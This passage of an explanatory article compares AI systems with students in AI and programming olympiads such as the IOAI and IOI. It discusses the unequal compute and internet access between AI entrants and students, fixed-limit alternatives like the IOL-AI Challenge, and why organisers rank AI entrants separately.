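Unlike the IOAI's problems, these have correct answers. A closer comparison is a heuristic programming contest, in which contestants keep improving a solution that nobody expects to be perfect. An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won such a contest on the website AtCoder against 804 people, using $1,300 worth of computing. OpenAI's AI later beat all the human contestants at an AtCoder contest too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

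The IOAI's problems may still be harder for AI systems than ordinary machine-learning work. The IOAI chooses problems partly for "hammer resistance", meaning that off-the-shelf methods and brute force should not be enough. A coding agent that tries every standard method would probably earn partial credit but need a new idea to score higher. But AI systems have found new ideas in mathematics, and the IOAI format suits them, since they can test many ideas in six hours and see a score for each submission. The strongest systems of 2026 would therefore probably have been competitive with the best students in Astana, and may well have beaten them.

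### How fair a comparison would be

The students in Beijing all had identical machines, while an AI entrant may use as much hardware as it can afford. A company with 100 GPUs would have 600 GPU-hours in a six-hour session, compared with six for a student with one GPU, and could try a hundred ideas at once.

Kaggle reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Every submitted program runs on one GPU, so an entrant can't win by submitting a program that needs a data centre. But the extra hardware still helps the system work out which program to submit.

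Internet access is just as unequal. AI entrants only have to declare it, along with search tools, private tools and any libraries that the students could not use. In 2025, IOAI refused to let students read papers on arXiv, partly because the papers contain code that could give an unfair advantage and partly because six hours was too little time to read them properly. An AI system can read dozens of papers in a few minutes and adapt their code, so it gains more from internet access than a student would.

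The students had one advantage in the first round because they had already done the home tasks. The IOAI offered AI entrants a starter kit with problems from earlier years but did not mention giving them the home tasks. The second round would therefore give a better comparison between the students and the AI systems.

Whether the unequal conditions matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that wants to know whether an AI system could do this kind of work has no reason to limit it to one GPU, as long as the company knows the cost. But the organisers would need to give the system and the students equal resources to find out whether it solves problems better than they do.

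The linguistics olympiad tried both approaches in 2026. *The IOL-AI Challenge*, by Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, describes a contest in which every entry had 30 minutes on a single T4 GPU. It drew 731 submissions from 46 teams, and members of the olympiad's jury marked solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. The organisers also tested 15 models without the limit. The IOAI could do the same by adding a category with a fixed compute limit and no internet access.

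### Why the AI systems have their own ranking

The IOAI says it keeps the rankings apart mainly to protect the integrity and independence of the student contest and to make the AI results a public resource for teaching and research. It adds in its rules that AI models "will never overshadow human capabilities, resilience and ingenuity". The results in mathematics and informatics already make this doubtful as a prediction about scores. The practical case for separate rankings is stronger, because in a joint ranking a company with a large computing budget could take medals away from the students whom olympiads exist to encourage.

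The informatics olympiad had similar worries when it let AI companies take part in 2025. According to minutes from IOI (2025), one company competed on site and two competed remotely, starting an hour after the students. The organisers had signed no agreements with the companies and had protocols only for the one on site. Committee members complained about the lack of transparency and advance notice, and hoped that AI would not "chew up the headlines".

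The president of the informatics olympiad (IOI) wanted a more formal AI contest in 2026. By February its committee had not agreed to hold one, according to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026). The committee set up a working group and proposed to include Ali Sharifi-Zarchi, who appears to be the Ali Sharifi who leads the IOAI's scientific committee. The IOAI applied a lesson from 2025 by publishing rules before its own contest began.

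A separate ranking keeps the medals for the students, but companies can still compare their systems with them. In 2025, OpenAI took part in a separate online track and announced that it would have placed sixth among the students. Now that the Astana problems are public, any laboratory can run its system on them and announce a similar result without waiting for the IOAI's jury.
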